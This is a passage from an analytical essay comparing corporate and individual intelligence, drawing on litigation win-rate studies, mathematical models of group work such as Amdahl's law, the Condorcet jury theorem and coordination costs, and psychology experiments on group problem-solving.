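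A large corporation can also bear the risk of losing a case more easily than an individual can. For example, an accident victim might have an even chance of winning $100,000. Her claim is worth $50,000 on average, but she might accept $35,000 because she can't afford to risk getting nothing. An insurer with a thousand such claims can take the risk on each of them, since the wins and losses will roughly balance. It saves an average of $15,000 on every claim that settles at her price. The insurer doesn't need to reason better than she does about her case, or even to disagree with her about the odds.

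The most interesting advantage Galanter describes is that a repeat player can influence the law itself. Court decisions serve as precedents, so a repeat player can lose money on one case to get a better rule for the next hundred. Galanter draws an example from Stewart Macaulay's research on American carmakers and their dealers. A federal law, the Good Faith Act, allowed dealers to sue when a manufacturer cancelled their franchise unfairly, but the courts had yet to work out what counted as good faith. The manufacturers could settle with dealers whose facts were strong and fight those whose facts were weak. They might spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case they could have settled for $10,000. The dealers mostly wanted money, so they took the settlements, and the courts heard a series of cases that favoured the manufacturers.

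This is probably the best evidence from litigation for a distinctively corporate kind of intelligence, because the strategy runs across many cases and years and no single dealer was in a position to adopt it. But any dealer could have understood it, and one competent lawyer at headquarters could have thought of it. To carry it out, the manufacturers needed a stream of cases and enough money to choose among them.

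Organisation can also make a repeat player act less sensibly than a single person would. Galanter cites research on insurance companies whose staff took large claims to court when settling would have been better for the company. Approving a huge settlement could damage an employee's career, whereas a loss in court was somebody else's decision. An individual who owned the whole company would not have had this reason to go to court.

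### How much more often do the stronger parties win?

*Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) is the best-known early test of whether Galanter's theory holds for appeals. The researchers sampled 5,904 decisions by the supreme courts of 16 American states between 1870 and 1970, and could classify the parties and the result in more than 5,300 of them. The court opinions rarely revealed the parties' wealth, so the researchers assumed, for example, that business organisations were generally stronger than individuals and that state governments were stronger than either.

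Wheeler and colleagues compared how often each side won when it was the one appealing, rather than simply counting wins, because state supreme courts tend to uphold the decision under appeal. Whoever appealed won only about 40% of the time. Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs, a net advantage of 5.2 percentage points for the stronger parties.

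Business organisations had an advantage of only 1.8 points over individuals. Railroads, banks, manufacturers and insurers, which were more likely to have money and legal experience, had an advantage of 5.2 points. The gap widened to 9.3 points for landlords against tenants, creditors against debtors and employers against workers, where the researchers could be surer which side was stronger. Wheeler and colleagues point out that the crude categories probably hid some of the real advantage. Even so, this advantage is far smaller than the gap between one engineer and two billion lines of code.

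Individuals also beat companies routinely. Business organisations lost 50.7% of their cases against individuals in the sample. The figures for railroads, which were among the largest companies of the period, imply that individuals won 97 of 184 cases against them, or about 53%. This was partly because the railroads had brought most of these appeals after losing in a lower court, and appeals usually fail, but the individuals who won those appeals had beaten a railroad in both courts.

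Wheeler and colleagues concluded that the stronger parties' advantage came mainly from their greater capacity to litigate, including their choice of which cases to fight, rather than from favouritism in the law or among judges. They argued that pro-business law should also have helped small businesses, and deference to government should have helped small towns, but both did badly against their larger counterparts.

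Lawyers explained part of the stronger parties' advantage. Appellants with a law firm won 41.7% of their appeals against opponents with a solo lawyer, while appellants with a solo lawyer won 34.7% of theirs against opponents with a firm. But when both sides had firms, the stronger party still had an advantage of 5.4 points. The study's best statistical models left about 80% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

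In disputes between private parties, the stronger side's advantage shrank from 6.3 points in 1870–1900 to 1.8 points in 1940–1970. American companies grew enormously over the same period. If an organisation's size translated directly into better legal reasoning, we would expect the advantage to have grown. However, the law was also becoming more favourable to workers and consumers, which may have hidden some improvement on the companies' side.

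Later studies disagree about how large the advantage is, and it seems to depend on the court. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time*, which covers the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988, found that stronger parties were much more likely to win, even allowing for the judges' political leanings. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* found that litigants with more resources did not consistently do better in the US Supreme Court. Brace and Hall, in *Haves versus Have Nots in State Supreme Courts*, examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996 and found that the weaker side's chances depended heavily on the context and on how the courts were set up.

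Szmer and colleagues looked more closely at why stronger parties win. They interviewed over 60 federal appeals judges and analysed decisions from 1997 to 2002. They measured the quality of each side's lawyers by combining the arguing lawyer's experience, the prestige of that lawyer's law school and the size of the legal team. Stronger parties hired better lawyers by this measure, and better lawyers made a win more likely whoever the client was.

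In separate tests of the three ingredients, team size mattered in every version of the analysis, while experience and law school prestige each stopped mattering in some versions. This is some evidence that a group of lawyers produces better arguments than one lawyer, but it isn't conclusive, because clients may put more lawyers on the cases they expect to win.

The federal government was the most successful party in these courts. The lawyers who argued its cases had appeared in an average of 56.6 earlier federal appeals, compared with 10.6 for those who argued for large corporations. Anyone who treats success in court as a measure of intelligence would have to conclude that the US government is more intelligent than the corporations it faces, which few people who make the argument from litigation seem to intend.

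### What a win is evidence of

Win rates are an unreliable measure of ability because most disputes never reach a decision. When both sides can see that the company would win, they have good reason to settle and save the cost of a trial, so the cases that go to court are mostly ones that could go either way. The standard theory therefore predicts that plaintiffs will win about half the time, as Hylton (1993) explains in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. On this theory, even a company with far better lawyers than its opponents might win only half its trials, because its advantage would show up in the settlements.

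Hylton predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half the time when defendants have better information. A company that has injured a customer usually knows more than the customer about what went wrong, so it may win more often even if it reasons no better.

Win rates also depend on the mix of cases. Lahav and Siegelman attributed perhaps 60% of a ten-year fall in the win rate in federal courts to a change in the kinds of case people brought. Appeals are a further selection, since *Litigant Status and Trial Court Appeal Mobilization* reports that the losing side in a federal civil trial rarely appeals. Galanter cites figures showing that the federal government took only a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. A party that appeals only its best cases will look cleverer than one that appeals everything. Choosing cases well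 takes intelligence, but a person with only one case can't show it because they have no others to choose from.

Some of these problems can make the corporation look less capable than it is. Statistics on decided cases leave out customers who never sue because they expect to be overwhelmed, and companies that avoid lawsuits by drafting their contracts well. *A Classic at 25*, a reflection on Galanter's article, argues that success in court has little to do with the power of the "haves". The small gaps in Wheeler and colleagues' figures therefore can't rule out a large corporate advantage elsewhere in the legal system, but they do undermine any simple inference from courtroom victories to superior reasoning.

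Much of the skill in these cases comes from outside the company. IBM relied on the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, which Tech Monitor credits with IBM's success in several antitrust cases. Corporations generally rely on outside law firms, whose revenue from business customers has averaged about $214 billion a year since 2000, in 2017 dollars, according to figures in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). While these lawyers work on a corporation's case, they are components of it and add to what it can do. But the same firm might have worked for the other side, and the corporation's own contribution is often the ability to pay.

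Even the most expensive advocates may add little at the Supreme Court. Lat, in *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All*, reports that clients pay more than $2,000 an hour for leading Supreme Court advocates and gain only a slight edge. Yoon, a researcher whose work Lat discusses, explains that clients would rather not take chances when the fee is tiny compared with what is at stake. One advocate, Lisa Blatt, did win 88.9% of the time regardless of which side she represented. Some of that may be luck or a good choice of cases. If the rest is skill, much of it is Blatt's own, and any client rich enough can hire her.

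A court may also be impressed by a party's argument and still rule against that party. Above the Law, a legal news site, looked at briefs from leading law firms and found that some influenced how the court described the law even though the side that filed them lost on the facts.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that wins measure the quality of the lawyers. It describes a model trained to forecast the outcome of civil cases from documents filed beforehand. The most useful information was how comparable earlier cases had ended, followed by the area of law and the types of party. Once the model had the case record and the comparable cases, adding the names of the law firms improved its forecasts little. This suggests that a case's facts and the existing law constrain the result more than the identity of the lawyers does, although good lawyers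 may already have improved the record used for the forecast.

### Opponents can organise too

An individual can sometimes get the advantages of a repeat player by hiring a specialist lawyer. Lawyers for injured people often take a share of the winnings instead of charging in advance, which lets a client with no money bring a case. A lawyer who handles hundreds of such claims gains experience that the clients lack. Galanter doubted that such specialists cancel out the company's advantage. In the United States in 1974, they tended to work alone, had less prestige than corporate lawyers, and had little incentive to look beyond the current case. Groups with a common cause could do better by employing their own permanent lawyers, as the civil rights organisation NAACP did.

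Smaller companies can sue larger ones, with mixed results. IBM employed more than a quarter of a million people when Telex, a much smaller rival, beat it at trial in 1973, according to Reason's *IBM* (1974). An appeals court reversed the judgment two years later. Time's *The Case of the Century* counted 20 private antitrust suits against IBM since 1969 and found that no plaintiff had yet won, though many cases were still pending or on appeal. Weak suits or favorable law would explain IBM's record as well as skill at litigation would.

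The argument from litigation usually mentions "decades of precedent." Judges built up this precedent over generations, mostly in cases that had nothing to do with the corporation now citing it. The corporation's opponent can use the same decisions, and even a lawyer practising alone can cite a ruling from 1890. A corporation can afford to search precedent more thoroughly, but that is an advantage in labour, and software has been making such labour cheaper.

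### What one lawyer can do with software

Document review used to be the part of a lawsuit that most clearly required many people. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack compared two of the best computer-assisted reviews from a 2009 research exercise with reviews in which people read every document. In the computer-assisted reviews, people judged samples or wrote rules, and software used these to sort the rest. On average, these reviews found at least as many relevant documents and selected far fewer irrelevant ones, although people looked at only about one document in fifty.

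In the earlier example of a million documents, this would leave 20,000 for people to read. At 50 an hour, one lawyer would need 400 hours, or ten weeks instead of ten years. The comparison used particularly good software-assisted efforts, so an average one might do worse. Still, a hundred people assigned to cope with the volume by reading everything can be both slower and less accurate than a small team with the right tools.

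Software may also give a lone lawyer some of the experience that Galanter attributed to repeat players. The model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* predicted wins, losses and settlements correctly for about three in five documents, whereas always guessing the most common outcome would have been right for 45%. When the model was most confident of a win or a loss, it was right 95–97% of the time, but it was that confident for only about one document in twenty. An accident victim's lawyer with such a tool would occasionally know the odds as well as the insurer does, but the client would still be unable to spread her risk over a thousand claims.

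Researchers have also begun to test AI systems on larger pieces of legal work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* draws on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey that scores systems against set criteria on 1,251 legal matters in 24 areas of law. A lawyer working alone would also need to know how often such a system invents a precedent or overlooks the decisive one, because she has no colleagues to catch the mistake before it reaches the judge.

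A corporation's private files may not preserve its lead for long. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) compares two hypothetical law firms, one with a thousand letters by excellent lawyers and the other with a thousand by average ones. A language model trained on the first set would write better letters. But the article argues that this advantage probably wouldn't last, partly because good legal documents are hard to keep private in an adversarial system, where lawyers have to give the other side a copy of their briefs.

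## What models predict when many people work on one task

Codebases and lawsuits both mix work that many people can share with work that falls to one person. Simple mathematical models can roughly estimate how much extra people help with each kind of work. People can combine their efforts in at least four ways: divide the work, give each part to a specialist, collect many ideas and keep the best, or vote. The gains from these methods grow at very different rates as more people join, and coordination uses up some of the gains.

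### Dividing the work

The standard model of divided work comes from computing. Amdahl (1967) doubted that connecting many processors would make computers much faster. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in order. Even if programmers halved that share, he thought, housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

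His paper contained no equations, but later writers turned its argument into a formula, which they named Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here N is the number of workers, and s is the serial share, the fraction of one worker's time spent on steps that can't be divided among several people. Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 hours, of which 50 hours (5%) are serial. Ten people need 50 + 950/10 = 145 hours, so they finish 6.9 times faster. A hundred people need 59.5 hours and a thousand need about 51, which makes them 16.8 and 19.6 times faster. Going from a hundred people to a thousand saves only about 8.5 hours. The job takes at least 50 hours with any number of people, so they can never finish more than 20 times faster.

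Amdahl's law ignores the time people spend coordinating, so real teams should do worse than it predicts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports how long teams of different sizes, made up of AI language models, took to finish the same work. The speed-ups stayed within Amdahl's limit, and extra members hardly helped on highly serial tasks.

Much of the serial share of a corporation's work is probably thinking about something new. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models people working with AI agents, using the novel part of a task in place of s. In the model, agents can share the routine parts, but a person has to think through the novel part. A lawsuit seems similar, since a hundred document reviewers can't do much until somebody has decided what the case is about.

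Gustafson (1988) replied to Amdahl in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reporting that a machine with 1,024 processors had run three scientific programs between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster than one processor would have. The serial share of these programs was 0.4–0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people with a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem on it, and the processors can share most of the added work.

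He therefore held the time fixed and asked how much more work the larger machine could do. If a thousand people spend 5% of their working time on serial steps and divide the rest perfectly, they do about 950 times as much work as one person could in the same time (0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000). The limit of 20 no longer applies because the job has grown with the workforce.

Gustafson's version fits Google's codebase better than Amdahl's, since the company has used its extra programmers mostly to build more software. Amdahl's version is a better fit when a company needs one particular answer by a deadline.

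### Throughput and latency

Gustafson's formula measures throughput, while Amdahl's measures latency. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, illustrates the difference with two ways of sending a large file. A dial-up internet connection starts delivering the file almost at once but carries very little data per second. A one-terabyte disk sent by post may take two days to arrive, but it carries an average of about 46 million bits a second, around 800 times as much as a dial-up line.

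Miles compares corporations to the disk. In 2015 Google's developers together made a change about every 1.8 seconds of an eight-hour day, a throughput far beyond any person's. But an engineer there may wait hours to learn that her change has broken something, while a programmer working alone on a small program could run all her tests and know within minutes.

According to Miles, a system can't have lower latency than its slowest component, so a company made of people can't react faster than a person. This is true when the work has to pass through that component. If five managers must approve a price change one after another and each takes a day, the change takes a week, whereas a shopkeeper can change the label in a minute. But the rule doesn't apply to the total time for a job that people can divide. The hundred document reviewers finished years sooner than one lawyer would have, although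 none of them read any faster. The minimum time for such a job is set by the part that must be done in sequence.

A company can also respond faster than a typical person because it employs somebody who already knows the answer. Its tax lawyer may answer in a minute a question that would take most people a week of reading, but the company is still only as fast as that lawyer. Software can be faster than any of the staff, but Miles leaves it out, assuming for simplicity that corporations don't use AI.

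### Giving each part to a specialist

Amdahl's law treats workers as interchangeable, but employees are not. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its employees can.

In the simplest model of specialisation, the group's ability in each field equals the ability of its best member in that field:

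group's score in a field = highest score of any member in that field

Miles's example is a rocket, which needs people who understand engines, aerodynamics, structures and avionics (the electronics on board). Suppose four engineers each score 90 out of 100 in a different one of these fields and 30 in the other three, so each averages 45. If they all stick to their own fields, the team scores 90 in all four. A brilliant all-rounder who scored 70 in everything would design a worse rocket than the team, although she would beat three of its four members in any one field.

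However, the team doesn't score above 90 in any field. Miles calls this superhumanly broad intelligence rather than superhumanly high intelligence. The distinction is useful, but it makes specialisation sound weaker than it is. A rocket is a single product, and if no individual could score 90 in all four fields, then no individual could design one as good. The team's broader knowledge produces a better rocket, which is presumably why Arbital predicts that Boeing would design a far better airliner than one of its engineers could.

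The model also takes the scores as given, but the organisation may be part of the reason the specialists score 90. An engineer who can leave aerodynamics to a colleague has more time to study engines, while engineers working separately would each have to spread their effort over four fields. AI Impacts also points out that learning something from another person often takes less effort than working it out alone. On the other hand, someone has to make sure the engine fits the rocket. If the engine designer and the structural engineer misunderstand each other, the rocket may fail even though both did excellent work.

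### Keeping the best idea

Some tasks have no obvious parts to divide among people. A company that needs a new strategy can instead ask everyone for a suggestion and keep the best one. Miles simulated how much this would help. He assumed that the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. In each of a hundred million runs, the simulation drew one idea for each member of the group and kept the highest score.

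The expected result follows from a standard formula:

expected best idea = average + standard deviation × e(N)

The factor e(N) is the expected highest value among N independent draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Under Miles's stated assumptions, the best of two ideas should score about 111 on average, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. Miles reports lower figures of about 107, 125 and 135. These would fit a standard deviation nearer 10, so he may not have used the one he states.

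The gains shrink quickly with either set of figures. The table uses the standard deviation of 20, and its last column shows the results if people's ideas have a correlation of 0.5, meaning they tend to be good or bad together.

| People | Expected best idea, if independent | Expected best idea, with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
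| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |

Going from one person to ten adds 31 points, but going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15. A million people would reach about 197, and everyone on earth about 228. Miles admits that assuming independence is too generous to corporations, because colleagues who trained at the same universities and read the same reports tend to miss the same opportunities. Correlation multiplies the gain by √(1 − correlation), or about 0.71 in the last column, so a thousand colleagues with that correlation do slightly worse than a hundred independent people.

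The thousand people in the independent case do far better than a typical person, who has about one chance in 1,700 of matching their expected score on any one try. But the winning idea always comes from one individual, and a typical person who could make a thousand fresh attempts would do as well as the group. In this model, then, the group mainly saves time. It also may not beat the best-person baseline, since someone whose average idea scored 165 would match a thousand ordinary colleagues on her first attempt.

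### Voting

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote, now called Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that one answer is correct, that everyone has the same chance of choosing it, that this chance is above one half, and that the votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

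With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So three mediocre judges together are right about 65% of the time. The same calculation for 101 voters gives about 98%. Unlike in the best-idea model, the group can be much more reliable than any of its members, because mistakes in different directions cancel out.

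The theorem also implies that if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, three voters produce a correct majority about 35% of the time and 101 voters about 2% of the time, so following one voter chosen at random would be more accurate. People may well be wrong more often than right about questions with a tempting wrong answer, and in those cases a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

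Weaker members can also make a group less accurate than its best member. Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time sits on a panel with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 74% of the time. A majority vote among independent voters who are each right 60% of the time would need at least 17 of them to be more accurate than the expert. A corporation that knows who its expert is may do better without a vote, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that institutions often lack reliable knowledge of who is competent.

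The assumption of independence causes more trouble. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their votes will still be correlated if they saw the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same noisy room. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of teams of AI models, gives an approximation that treats correlated voters as a smaller number of independent ones:

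effective number of voters = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between their votes, 101 voters count as about nine independent ones. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% if all 101 were independent. Adding more voters barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.1 = 10, which limits the majority's accuracy to about 74%. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reports a similar result for numerical estimates, such as forecasts of next year's sales, and notes that the upper limits tend to be very low.

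Misleading evidence also limits how accurate a group can be. If the documents everyone has read point to the wrong answer in one case out of ten, even a huge group of sensible people will be wrong in about one case out of ten. This is a serious problem for corporations because they deliberately give their staff the same training, data and reports. Sharing these makes employees better informed and helps them work together, but it also makes their errors more alike.

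Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer and that someone has already reduced to a choice. Voters can help decide whether a finished airliner design is safe, but they can't produce the design by majority vote.

### The cost of coordination

All four models so far leave out the effort of coordinating. In practice people have to talk to each other, and the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs, and Google's 25,000 developers made more than 312 million. A developer who spent five minutes a week talking with each of the others would have needed over 2,000 hours a week.

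*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on organising AI agents, includes a simple model of this burden. If each link to a colleague takes a fraction c of a person's time and everyone has a link to everyone else, the share of time left for work is 1 − c(n − 1). If each link takes 1%, ten people would spend 91% of their time working, and 50 people only 51%. The 50 would together produce as much as about 25 people who didn't have to coordinate. Adding anyone after the 51st would reduce total output, and at 101 people nobody would have time left for work.

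Other models also predict a peak, though real offices don't collapse so neatly. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) describes Gunther's extension of Amdahl's law, which adds an overhead that grows with the number of pairs of processors or robots. Past a certain size, each extra processor or robot reduces the performance of the whole system. In Amdahl's original formula, an extra worker may not help but never reduces performance.

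Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system at IBM. In 1975 he drew on that experience to state what programmers now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need time to learn the project, and the people who teach them have to stop working on it.

Suppose ten programmers have 40 person-weeks of work left, so they should finish in four weeks. Their manager adds five newcomers, who contribute nothing for three weeks and each take up half of an experienced colleague's time. In those three weeks the team completes 22.5 person-weeks of work instead of 30. All 15 people then finish the remaining 17.5 in just under 1.2 weeks, so the project ends slightly later than it would have without help. This calculation leaves out any extra communication as the number of possible pairs rises from 45 to 105. But if the team had started with 80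 person-weeks of work, the newcomers would have cut the time from eight weeks to less than seven. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and whether it holds depends on how late the help arrives.

Corporations reduce the burden mainly by organising work so that most pairs of employees never need to talk. In a hierarchy, an employee deals with a manager and perhaps a few subordinates. A hierarchy of n people has only n − 1 reporting links, so the 25,000 developers would need 24,999 links instead of 312 million. If each link again takes 1% of the time of each person it connects, the average time left for work in *Avalon-M1*'s model is 1 − 2c(n − 1)/n, which stays at about 98% at any size.

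This arrangement causes delay and some loss of information. If every manager has ten subordinates, a company of 25,000 needs five levels below the chief executive. A message between employees in different branches may have to go up five links and down five. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to organise unreliable problem-solvers, shows that when every step in a chain must go right and errors are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable therefore deliver the message intact only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In most companies employees also telephone each other directly, but every such shortcut adds a link to the network.

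Modular design addresses the same problem by dividing the product into parts. Designers agree in advance on how the parts will connect, so people can change the inside of one part without consulting everyone else. If a hundred people all have to consult each other, there are 4,950 pairs. If they are split into ten teams of ten, and one person from each team deals with the other teams, there are 450 pairs within teams and 45 between them, a tenth of the original total. Google's system of directory owners and reviewers does much the same for its codebase.

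Modularity helps only when the problem can be divided along the boundaries between modules. A fault caused by how six parts interact may require six teams to work together, and each team may have good evidence that its own part works. If one person understood all six parts, that person would have an advantage over the company in finding the fault.

### Recognising a good idea

Another generous assumption in the best-idea model is that the group always knows which idea is best. Miles argues that the need to recognise good ideas limits a corporation's intelligence, because the company will use an employee's brilliant idea only if the people in charge see that it is brilliant.

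A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the deciders give every idea a score, and their scores have a correlation r with the ideas' true quality. If both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the idea they choose is:

average + r × standard deviation × e(N)

Perfect judges, with an r of 1, get the 165 in the table when they choose from a thousand independent ideas. Judges with an r of 0.5 get only about 132, roughly what perfect judges would get from ten or eleven ideas. Judges with an r of 0 choose at random and get 100 no matter how many people they ask. A company whose leaders judge ideas poorly may therefore gain more from better judges than from a hundred times as many suggestions.

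Miles's example is a move that the program AlphaGo made in a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Move 37 of one game surprised the experts so much that a commentator thought it was a mistake, but Miles says it more or less won the game. He argues that a corporation of human players would never have made the move, because even if somebody had suggested it, the others would almost certainly have rejected it.

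That goes further than Arbital's point that a company plays Go little better than its best player. Here somebody in the company has found the superhuman move, but the company still doesn't play it. More suggestions wouldn't help, and neither would a vote, since most strong players thought the move was bad. When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

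However, if people can test an idea cheaply, they can adopt a solution that nobody could have recognised as good beforehand. A drug company can learn from trials that a compound works even if none of its chemists expected it to work or can explain why it does.

Aksu's central result is that passing such a test multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by the test's likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a right proposal passes divided by the chance that a wrong one does. If only one proposal in ten is right, the odds start at 1 to 9. A test that passes 90% of right proposals and 10% of wrong ones has a ratio of 9, so a proposal that passes has even odds of being right. After a second such test the odds are 9 to 1, and after a third they are 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. On average the company would have to try about 14 proposals to find one that passes all three tests.

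Nobody in this process needs to understand why the winning proposal works, and whoever made it can be a mediocre judge of ideas. The tests' errors must be independent, though. If all three tests miss the same kind of fault, the second and third add much less than calculated. Somebody also has to choose tests that measure what the company wants. This takes judgement, but it is often easier than judging the solutions.

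Testing therefore does more to free a corporation from the recognition limit when tests are inexpensive. Software is close to the ideal case, because a program can run thousands of tests on a change before anyone commits it. Rockets are harder to test. Miles remarks that anyone can tell a rocket is bad when it explodes, but spotting the fault in the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a good rocket. A company with enough money can launch several rockets and learn from each explosion, which few individuals could afford.

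A corporation may have no way to test a merger, a ten-year strategy or an argument in court except by trying it once. Even the result is weak evidence, since a good strategy can fail through bad luck. A corporation depends most on the judgement of a few people in decisions like these, and having 25,000 employees helps mainly by giving those people more options to choose from.

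## What experiments find when groups are compared with individuals

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since at least the 1920s, and have found that groups do better at many puzzles but worse at thinking up ideas. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the choice of baseline. Four people working together usually do better than one person, but they may do worse than four people who work alone and pool their answers afterwards. Psychologists call the people who work alone a nominal group, which is the equal-numbers baseline.

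### Solving puzzles

Early experiments mostly compared groups with a typical person. AI Impacts reports that Gordon found in 1924 that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that Gurnee found in 1936 that groups got through mazes faster and with fewer false moves than individuals. The best-known early experiment is Shaw's, from 1932. She gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class, 21 of whom worked alone while others worked in five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three people. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is present.

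The groups succeeded in 8 of their 15 attempts (53%), while the individuals succeeded in 5 of 63 (8%). This looks like an enormous advantage, but a group of four has four chances of including somebody who could have solved the puzzle alone. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, worked out how much of the groups' lead this explains. If one person has a chance p of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four people can solve it is:

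1 − (1 − p)⁴

This formula turns Shaw's typical-person comparison into an equal-numbers one.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Expected for groups if one able member is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Moving a stack of discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

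On the first and last puzzles, the groups did only slightly better than the formula predicts, and with five groups the difference could easily be luck. The result on the missionaries puzzle is harder to explain, because three groups solved it and no individual did. Lorge and Solomon calculated about a 3% chance of so large a gap if the groups gained nothing from working together. But two of the five groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so most of the successes came from two unusually able groups.

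Lorge and Solomon also showed how a group can solve a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone. Suppose the puzzle has two stages, and 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A group will succeed if it contains someone who can do both stages, or one person for each. On these assumptions, 61% of groups of four would succeed, almost exactly the success rate on the husbands and wives puzzle. Lorge and Solomon picked the percentages to fit that result, so the match doesn't confirm the model. But the model does show that a group can succeed by combining partial solutions, without any member thinking better than they would have alone.

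The mistakes Shaw recorded on this puzzle are consistent with that. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move wrong, but none of the five groups did. If 8 people in 21 can see the right first move, about 85% of groups of four will include at least one such person, and there is a 45% chance that all five groups will.

The person who sees the right move must also persuade the others. Shaw thought groups did well because their members corrected each other. AI Impacts notes some evidence for this from two of her other problems, which nobody solved. Most suggestions that groups rejected on those problems were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

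In 1952 Taylor and Faust had students play Twenty Questions alone, in pairs or in fours. The groups again did better than the typical person working alone, although the fours were hardly better than the pairs. But people working alone were more efficient when measured by total working time. Four people who find the answer in four minutes have used sixteen minutes of labour, so they must be four times as fast as one person to be equally efficient.

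A harder test for a group is to beat the *best* of an equal number of individuals, because merely containing a good solver then gives it no advantage. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) set this test in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, using a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each turn, the solvers proposed a sum in letters and learned the answer in letters. They then proposed a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was right. For example, if the letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 and A + B has a two-letter answer, the first letter of the answer must stand for 1, since two digits can't add up to more than 18. A longer sum can reveal more, but it takes more thought to design and interpret.

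In an experiment with 760 students at the University of Illinois, groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns to solve puzzles than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex sums, according to Scientific American. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found that groups of three also beat the best of an equal number of individuals on similar puzzles.

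These are probably the clearest laboratory results in favour of groups, because the groups reasoned better than the best of an equal number of people working alone. But they don't show that a group can beat the ablest individual, because Laughlin and colleagues did not compare their groups of five with the best solver in the whole sample, let alone with a professional codebreaker. On a bell curve, the best of five people is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 760 would be more than 3 above it.

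The result also depends on the task. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* describes an experiment in which people had to work out a hidden rule from evidence. Groups of four found the correct rule only about as often as the second-best of four individuals, but they matched the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that were implausible given the evidence. So these groups rejected errors well but sometimes failed to adopt the right answer when a member could have supplied it, which is the recognition problem that Miles describes in corporations.

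Groups seem better suited to memory tasks. Science News' *Groups recall travel details better than loners* describes a study by the biologist Ralf Kurvers and his colleagues, in which people tried to reconstruct station and airport announcements. After exchanging opinions and deciding by majority, groups recalled more than their most accurate member could alone. This again compares a group with the best of an equal number of individuals. Voting can work well here for the reason Condorcet gave, since people who mishear an announcement will often mishear different parts.

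Most of these experiments used people who had not worked together before, so the results may understate what colleagues can do. AI Impacts cites a 2015 study by McHaney et al. in which groups with a shared history detected lies better than newly formed groups. Earlier research had found that newly formed groups were no better than individuals at detecting lies.

### Thinking up ideas

According to AI Impacts, Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Research on brainstorming shows the same difference between solving and inventing much more strongly. Osborn, who popularised the method in the 1950s, told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and avoid criticism. He claimed that the average person would think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

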